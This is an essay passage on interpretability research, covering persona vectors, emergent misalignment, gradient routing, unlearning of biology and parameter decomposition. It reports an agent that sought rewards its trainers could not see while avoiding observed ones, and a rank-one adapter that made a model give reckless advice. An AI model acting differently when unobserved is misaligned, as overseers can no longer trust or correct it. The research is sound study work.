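Researchers can change a model's disposition with even fewer numbers. One way is to add a persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method requires only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It automatically extracts two groups of activations, one from when the model shows the trait and one from when it doesn't, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages. If the activations average (3, 1) when the model flatters the user and (1, 1) when it doesn't, the vector for flattery is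 (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring the activations along the vector's direction. One group extracted ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and showed that combining them by addition and subtraction could control several traits at once.

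A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, so it can't be where the model stores a disposition. If a model flatters people without any intervention, some of its weights must shift the activations along the flattery direction, and others must turn that shift into flattering words. We can't tell from the direction alone how many weights are involved or where they are.

Fine-tuning can make an equally simple change permanent. Some models that learn a narrow kind of bad behaviour start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers developed a way to produce this with a single rank-one component. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the phenomenon is, uses the same approach on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. It leaves all of these parameters as they are and trains only an adapter, which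 adds one component to a weight matrix:

$$W'=W+s\,b\,a^{\top}$$

The adapter reads along the direction a and writes along the direction b, and s is a fixed scaling factor. It is trained on risky financial advice. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the adapter would have 10,000 numbers, or less than one for every million parameters in the model.

Subtracting the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the new disposition has component storage, but only in the same weak sense as a fact written into a model with ROME.

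The bad behaviour may depend on more than those 10,000 numbers. A model could have an activation t that is normally 0, and weights throughout its later layers that produce careful advice on 1,000 subjects when t is 0 and reckless advice when t is 1. (It might have learned both from text by careful and reckless people.) To make this model give reckless financial advice, an adapter would only have to set t to 1, which a single component can do. The model would then also give reckless advice about medicine and driving, even if the adapter's training included no examples of either. The adapter would only switch the behaviour on, and the knowledge of what reckless medical advice sounds like would still be in the weights that deal with medicine.

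The breadth of emergent misalignment is a reason to expect something like this. Financial advice contains little information about what bad advice on other subjects looks like, so the model must have had most of that information already. Real models may not have a single activation that works like t, and the adapter might affect many later computations in different ways. If so, there is even less reason to think that the disposition is all in the adapter.

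The same problem arises when researchers remove weights instead of adding them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that harmful output from ordinary language models depends on a compact set of weights that researchers can prune. This is stronger evidence than an adapter provides, because these weights were already part of the model. But pruning the weights that set t to 1 would also stop the reckless advice on all 1,000 subjects, while leaving the weights that produce the advice intact. An unusual prompt or further training might then set t to 1 again.

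Researchers could test how widely the disposition is spread by leaving the switch on and removing later parts of the network one at a time. If it is widely spread, most removals should stop the reckless advice on a few subjects at most. If it has its own region, removing some small part should stop the advice on every subject without doing much other damage.

One could reply that the disposition is the switch itself, since two models that differ only in t differ in whether they are reckless. That is a reasonable use of the word, and in this sense dispositions can be functionally discrete, as long as flipping the switch doesn't affect the model's other abilities. But by a disposition people usually mean a whole set of behaviours, which is much more than the switch.

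### Reserving weights for a subject

Separable parts are hard to find in a trained network partly because ordinary training does little to create them. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed training so that they could decide in advance which part of a network learns from which data.

Training normally calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the weight should change to reduce the loss, and then adjusts all the weights. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example as they pass backwards through the network. The network learns from the example as usual where the mask is 1, but not where the mask is 0. It still uses all of its weights to process the example.

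In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, and penalized the network for using more numbers than necessary. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation. An ordinary network trained on only one group of digits can also reconstruct the other group well, so it must have learned features that serve both.

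In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, this coordinate was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. They call this effect absorption. What a region learns from the routed examples also helps with related ones, so the network makes smaller errors on those and its other parts have less to learn.

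The separation was much less clean when they tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and deleted these neurons after training. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage and on two texts about dangerous biology to see whether the knowledge would return.

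| | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Text about dangerous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the reserved neurons initially harmed the model's performance more on ordinary text than on biology, so those neurons weren't used only for virology. The model then recovered almost completely on ordinary text but less so on biology, which suggests that the neurons had also held something specific to the subject. The remaining difference was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those few words.

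They also used gradient routing to separate two dispositions in an agent that moved around a small artificial grid world containing a diamond and a ghost. Its trainers wanted it to go to the diamond, but in many episodes they couldn't see which of the two it had reached. The agent's input showed which squares they could see. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts they could see and seek out nearby ghosts they couldn't.

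Cloud and colleagues instead gave the network one module for each goal. When they saw the agent reach the diamond or the ghost, they updated only the module for that goal. An agent that used only the diamond module then headed for the diamond even when nobody could check. This worked to some extent even with only 1% oversight. This shows that training can confine a disposition to its own module, at least if the modules are built beforehand and the disposition is as simple as walking towards a ghost.

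### Removing biology from a language model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. In every layer, it reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's neurons for the subject that they want to remove. Training treats text differently depending on its label:

| Text | How the network processes it | Which weights learn from it |
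|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | With all its weights | The reserved weights |
| Labelled as something else | With the reserved weights set to zero | The other weights |
| Unlabelled | With all its weights | All weights |

At the end of training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. Because the model has already been trained without these weights, this should damage its knowledge of other subjects less than the deletion in the virology experiment did.

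They first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To imitate labelling mistakes, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was no more than 2% when at least 60% of the Spanish was labelled, and it was lower in larger models.

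Shilov and colleagues also looked at which weights new examples would change without masks, in a model trained with no mistakes in the labels. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights. This supports the idea of absorption, since the masks were no longer forcing the separation.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology, the main topic of just under 4% of the text. The removal raised the model's loss on biology more than leaving out the biology articles did. It even did so more than leaving out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, which probably contain a lot of biology. To check that the knowledge had really gone, they measured how much additional training it took to bring the loss on biology back down to that of an ordinary model:

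| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects too | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Training this way also made the model learn general knowledge about 5 or 6% more slowly, which may explain some of its slowness in relearning biology. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later stages of relearning looked the same as for a model never trained on the biology articles. That is still impressive, because their model had been trained on all of them.

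Both models in these experiments were tiny compared with today's leading ones. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions about biology. A model without the knowledge could still use it if someone put it in the prompt.

The method stores knowledge of biology regionally, in weights that other subjects don't need. The storage isn't quite exclusive, because before the removal the model used all of its weights for text about biology, including those behind its general command of English. The method also doesn't separate facts within biology, so a fact about whales and a fact about yeast may share the reserved weights as thoroughly as facts share weights in an ordinary model.

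### Transformers with very few weights

Gradient routing requires researchers to choose the subject in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made it harder to share weights throughout the network. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

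For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

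In one of the tasks, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit uses just nine connections, but its four main parts have 41 in total, so most of their connections aren't for this task. Some of the parts also respond to other things, so even here the skill is stored in a region of the network that isn't reserved for it.

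Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that the model then wrote one bracket where it should have written two. The model had learned a shortcut that works for short lists rather than the general procedure for matching brackets. Locating a skill exactly can therefore show that it differs from the skill the model's behaviour suggested.

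Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. In the circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether the remaining weights in such models have clear individual roles. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where this changed the model's predictions, and had another language model describe those places with a short rule. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". They then switched the weight on only where the rule applied, and afterwards only where it didn't. The rule passed if the weight had at least 75% of its effect in the first case and at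 most 25% in the second. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on code | 15% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, since they have the same design. It suggests that sparsity gives more weights a recognizable role, but most still don't have one. Some weights may have failed only because the language model didn't find the right rule. A weight that matters around words for speaking doesn't hold a fact or skill by itself, so even the weights that passed aren't examples of content stored in a single unit.

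### From separated networks to ordinary ones

Gradient routing and weight-sparse training show that networks don't have to mix everything they learn in the same weights. Ordinary training produces this mixing because it rewards low loss, not separation. Separation also makes training less efficient, which helps explain why training would favour mixing. Keeping one subject apart slows learning by a few per cent, while keeping almost everything apart takes at least 100 times as much compute. None of these experiments measured how much efficiency a network would lose if each of a million facts had its own weights.

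Training that confines knowledge to chosen weights tells us little about how ordinary models store it. Shilov and colleagues know where biology is stored in their model because they put it there, but an ordinary model trained on the same articles could store it anywhere. RMU disrupts a model's representations of biology but may leave most of the stored knowledge intact. If so, the knowledge would come back quickly wherever it was stored, so the quick recovery after RMU is weak evidence that ordinary models store biology too diffusely to remove.

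Gao and colleagues offer some more direct evidence. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model to match an existing ordinary model layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, translated this change, and applied it to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

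The bridges show that the ordinary model represents the type of quotation mark in its activations and uses it. But networks with matching activations can divide up their weights differently, so the weights that the ordinary model uses for quotation marks may also serve thousands of other purposes.

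## Splitting trained weights into components

Researchers have to take apart a network's weights to find out how an ordinary network divides them up. Merullo and colleagues did this with a fixed formula and then removed the resulting components in bulk. Parameter decomposition instead searches for components that add up to the weights, such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Finding such a split in a trained language model would be direct evidence for component storage.

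### Which splits count

The four weights in the small memory for capitals, for example, can be split by capital or by column, but only the split by capital leaves one component unneeded when the memory receives a key. A search that rewards splits with few needed components would therefore select the split by capital, even without any information about capitals.

The network should still work when any of the unneeded components are removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose the search adds a component and its exact opposite. The two cancel, so the components still sum to the original weights and removing both changes nothing, but removing only one would change the output.

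Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For each text in the training data, one could invent a component that produces the right output for that text on its own, then add a final component so that they all sum to the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, and the components would match the network perfectly. But this is a lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the network.

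Requiring the unneeded components to be removable in any combination, partly as well as fully, rules out such splits. The lookup table fails this test because any made-up components that remain interfere with the one the text needs.

### From attributions to an opponent

The method has gone through three versions in about 15 months. Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, and each component is another list of the same length, so a component can extend over several layers. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the network's output, then trains the components with the highest estimates to reproduce that output on their own. It also trains the whole set of components to add up to the original weights and penalizes complicated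 components.

Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks whose correct components they knew. In the toy model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature, and these matched the columns of the weight matrix with a small error. It also found the right components in a network whose functions each spanned more than one layer. So the method can find more parts than a layer has dimensions, and parts that no single layer contains. However, each feature in the toy model has its own weights, so recovering the columns doesn't show that the method can separate contents that share all their weights.

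The method was also impractical for larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, name three faults. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The method works only if researchers choose almost the right number of components per input in advance. And gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Their version, from June 2025, changes all three things. Each component is a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, and a weight matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns. Rank-one components also need far less memory. For the language model described below, 38,912 full-sized components would take about 1.1 trillion numbers to store, while the same number of rank-one components takes about 120 million.

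Instead of fixing the number of components per input, the method trains extra networks to predict each component's causal importance, g. A component with a g of 0 should be freely removable on that input, and one with a g of 1 should be needed in full. To check these predictions, training removes components by random amounts. It replaces each weight matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

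where each r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component always stays at full strength. If g is 0.4, its strength can be anything from 0.4 to 1. The network has to give nearly the same output whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. Importance should therefore stay high only where removal does damage.

However, a component can no longer extend over several layers, so researchers have to group rank-one components afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues still tested only toy models in 2025, but these included two on which the earlier method had failed.

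With thousands of components, the effects of random removals tend to cancel out, so training almost never encounters the rare combinations that do great damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved on to language models, they found that splits trained only with random removal could do worse than random guessing if someone deliberately chose a harmful combination. Their 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds a search that adjusts the numbers r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the components to withstand it.

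The 2026 version also discourages components with two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some rank-one components seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The new penalty for a component that is fully needed on s tokens in a batch is proportional to

$$s\log_2(1+s)$$

The penalty is 6 × log₂ 7 = 16.8 for a component needed on six tokens, but 12 in total for two components needed on three tokens each. Training therefore favours splitting a component whenever its functions occur on different tokens.

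### Ten thousand components in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the matrices that deal with the vocabulary. Of the 38,912 components, 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were needed at each token.

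The components reproduce the model fairly well, depending on how many of them are present:

| Version of the model | Loss on new text | Share of training after which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed components | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed components, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. The losses look close together because a language model learns basic patterns quickly and improves slowly after that. The roughly 200 components per token must therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

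A useful way to check any such method is to give it room for more parts and see whether it finds more. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often do, by splitting one latent into several. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components available, the number of live components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP, and these used nearly all the latents they were given.

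This figure is hard to reconcile with the 9,972 live components in the main decomposition, which had the same capacity as one of the runs in the comparison. Different definitions of "alive" don't explain the gap, since the comparison used a similar threshold, counting components that were active at least once in a million tokens. The paper gives no explanation. The comparison may have counted only MLP components, because transcoders imitate only MLPs. In that case, the remaining 3,000 or so would belong to attention. Either way, the number of live components stopped growing long before it reached capacity.

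The stable number of components is good evidence that the method doesn't simply use as many as it is allowed. It doesn't show that the model has exactly that many parts, because the number also depends on the method's penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if the penalty on components that do two jobs is too weak, the method tends to produce fewer components with more mixed roles.

The comparison with transcoders also suggests that the components reflect the model's own computation more closely than transcoder latents do. A transcoder can learn to compensate for errors made by transcoders earlier in the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the model's final output and then tested them under different conditions, the damage to the model's predictions grew by a factor of 3 to 20. Using only the needed components did about the same damage in all conditions.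 This makes sense because the components are pieces of the original matrices, and the computation still passes through the original neurons.

### One component across several heads

A single component can also span parts of the network that the architecture separates, such as attention heads. Each head computes a query from the current token and compares it with keys computed from the current and earlier tokens. The head then takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. This model has six heads per layer, but one matrix computes the queries for all six, so a single component can contribute to every head.

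Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly copies information from the token just before. In the second layer of this model, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others put less there. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query component and one key component, each with substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no visible difference.

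The two components isolate this behaviour, although it is spread across most of the heads. Someone who examined the heads one by one might have concluded that no separate part of the network was responsible for it. The components aren't much like a stored belief, though, since both are needed on more than 96% of tokens.

A more selective query component responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains" in most sentences, but it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", no key matches its query well enough to affect attention, so removing the component changes little. A component's effect can therefore depend on how other components respond to words elsewhere in the text.

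### Fourteen components or 158

The number of components needed to preserve a prediction depends heavily on how one removes the others. Given "< u , v", the model correctly predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve this prediction. They needed only 14 when they removed all the others completely and at once, but 158 when the set also had to withstand random and adversarial removals.

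The same pattern appeared with "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" at a probability of 0.586. Complete removal left six components, random removal left 14 and adversarial removal left 150. With only the six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose how much of the other components to keep.

The small sets are still informative. The six components form two paths. One passes the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But the whole model also contains components that favour other words, and it needs further components to suppress them. Removing all the competitors at once hides the role of these suppressing components.

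Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits. It could apply to the tiny circuits in weight-sparse transformers, for example, because Gao and colleagues found them while holding the rest of the network at its average activations. The set of parts that can produce an answer on its own may be much smaller than the set that produces it when the whole model is running.

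Even 158 may be too few, because the search for these sets used an opponent that took only four steps. For the princess prompt, four steps were enough to reduce the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 with all 150 components in place.

### How much removal a good split should survive

The whole decomposition also breaks down against a more persistent opponent. Bushnaq and colleagues let the opponent remove only components that the method had marked as unneeded, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones:

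| Steps taken by the opponent | Error (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

An error of 0 means identical predictions. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have an error of at most 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps are far worse than uniform guessing.

However, even a correct split can fail the test if an opponent chooses which components to remove. The memory that stores 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions is split correctly by construction, with one component for each fact. When it receives the key for one fact, each of the other components typically changes a given wrong answer's score by about 0.001, and these changes mostly cancel. An opponent who removed every component that lowered this score and kept the rest could raise it to about 3, well above the right answer's score of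 1.

For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues made the opponent in these measurements use the same removals for a whole batch of texts. In the memory, this would make the opponent much less effective, because a component that pushes the output towards a wrong answer for one key pushes it away from that answer for another. The errors in the table were measured with this restricted opponent, so noise on individual inputs probably doesn't account for all of them. The method must be marking some components as unneeded when the model depends on them in certain combinations.

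Bushnaq and colleagues suspect much better robustness is possible, but don't know how much is necessary. They suggest a split should at least survive the removals people would want to make in practice. For instance, someone deleting a model's knowledge of biology would remove a particular group of components, not the worst group an opponent could find.

### Rewriting the emoticons

If a component does what its label suggests, people should be able to edit it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":-(". They found six components in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of the six, kept its reading direction, and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised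 face, like ":o".

The edit worked and had limited effects on other text. Making the model put "o" after every colon would have affected more text, because most colons aren't part of an emoticon. The component's reading direction must therefore pick out something about the context.

To compare with the manual edit, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned small adapters for the same matrix, rewarding the letter "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalizing changes to the 20 tokens on either side. An adapter trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, fine-tuning did better on both. They had picked these examples by looking for places where the component mattered, so fine-tuning also relied on the decomposition.

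They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose emoticons on the grounds that a few of the model's components seemed to handle nothing else. They also say this was the first editing technique they tried, and they expect that better ones exist. Like a ROME edit, the edit shows that a new instruction can override what the model would otherwise have written. But ROME adds its own component, while this edit reused a reading direction the model had already learned, so it is somewhat better evidence about how the original model works.

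### Is this the hidden code?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon acknowledged that a hidden code in the weights, with a discrete part for each belief, would undermine their argument. The components meet some conditions for such a code better than others.

The components clearly persist, since they add up to the trained weights apart from a small remainder. A separate network, much larger than the language model, predicts which components are needed, but deleting it would leave the components in place.

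The evidence that researchers can remove components one at a time is encouraging but incomplete. In the bracket example, removing one of two MLP components lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as ")", so it still predicted a closing bracket but no longer the right type. In the princess example, removing a single attention component changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

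Henry's case also requires that everything else stay intact. The best evidence that it would is the test with random removals, in which the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84 even though most components were partly missing at every token. Removing a single component should usually do less harm. The failure against a persistent opponent matters less here, because Henry forgets one thing about his keys, not many things chosen to confuse him.

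The components are also inactive most of the time, as the code requires. Inspector Clouseau's case is harder. Suppose a model has one component for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train, and either is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. The model still reaches that conclusion if you remove either component, but not if you remove both. To pass its own test, the method has to mark one of the two as needed, but it could mark either, regardless of which one the model actually used. Stich found the same weakness in Clark's test for causes.

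Checking how strongly each component responds to the input, which Bushnaq and colleagues measure separately, would help. If only the train component responded strongly, it would be the better candidate. If both did, researchers would have to keep one at its actual activity while removing the other, as in causal abstraction.

In one test of whether the components are interpretable, a language model saw several texts on which a component mattered and one on which it didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It did about as well with these components as with ordinary transcoder latents. Many of the components have specific labels, such as newlines, "and" and other conjunctions, or opening angle brackets, but others are mixed. For example, the MLP component that helps identify a princess as female also responds in various other contexts, many of them scientific.

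Labels based on examples are weaker evidence than interventions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the strongest claims about a feature only if someone has intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour. The attention, bracket and emoticon components have passed such a test, but most of the 9,972 components have only a label.

A more basic problem is that none of these labels describes a belief. A rank-one component could hold a simple fact, as the component for Paris does in the small memory. But the components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe mostly deal with punctuation, grammar and formatting. Their closest example to a fact is that princesses are female, which the model seems to handle with components it also uses for women's names and other words about women. This fact may therefore have no component of its own, and removing the components involved would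 affect much else.

Closing brackets also involves dozens of components in several layers, many of which seem to specialize in brackets and similar marks. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping components that tend to be needed together, and one group has three components for opening angle brackets, in two layers. But they rarely used the groups, and the method misses components that work together at different tokens, as many of the bracket components do. So the bracket result fits component storage only if a piece of knowledge can correspond to a group of components rather than just one.

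The decomposition could easily have missed rare facts. A component for a fact that comes up once in ten million tokens would fall below the threshold for counting as alive, and leaving it out would barely change the average loss. A better test would be to decompose a model trained on invented biographies, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and see whether removing one component leaves the model unable to give one person's birth date. Until someone runs such a test, the decomposition provides little evidence about how language models store individual facts.

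It is also unclear whether there is a single set of components to find. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points, the average similarity between a component and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical component. Untrained components scored 0.01, so the runs did partly agree. The number of components was much more stable than the components themselves. Two types of standard transcoder were more consistent, scoring 0.61 and 0.81, but these scores compare single directions, which match more easily than the pairs of directions that make up components. For single directions, the decomposition scored about 0.5.

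The differences could mean that the method is still imperfect, or that the weights can be split equally well in many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there must be a single correct decomposition. They had called components with the right properties strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but added in a footnote that one would first have to "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy networks.

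The 1990 argument could still fail even if there were several equally good ways to split the weights. If researchers could remove the same fact with the same effects under every split, that fact would be functionally discrete. But if the train component were active under one split and idle under another, there might be no answer to the question of which belief Clouseau used.
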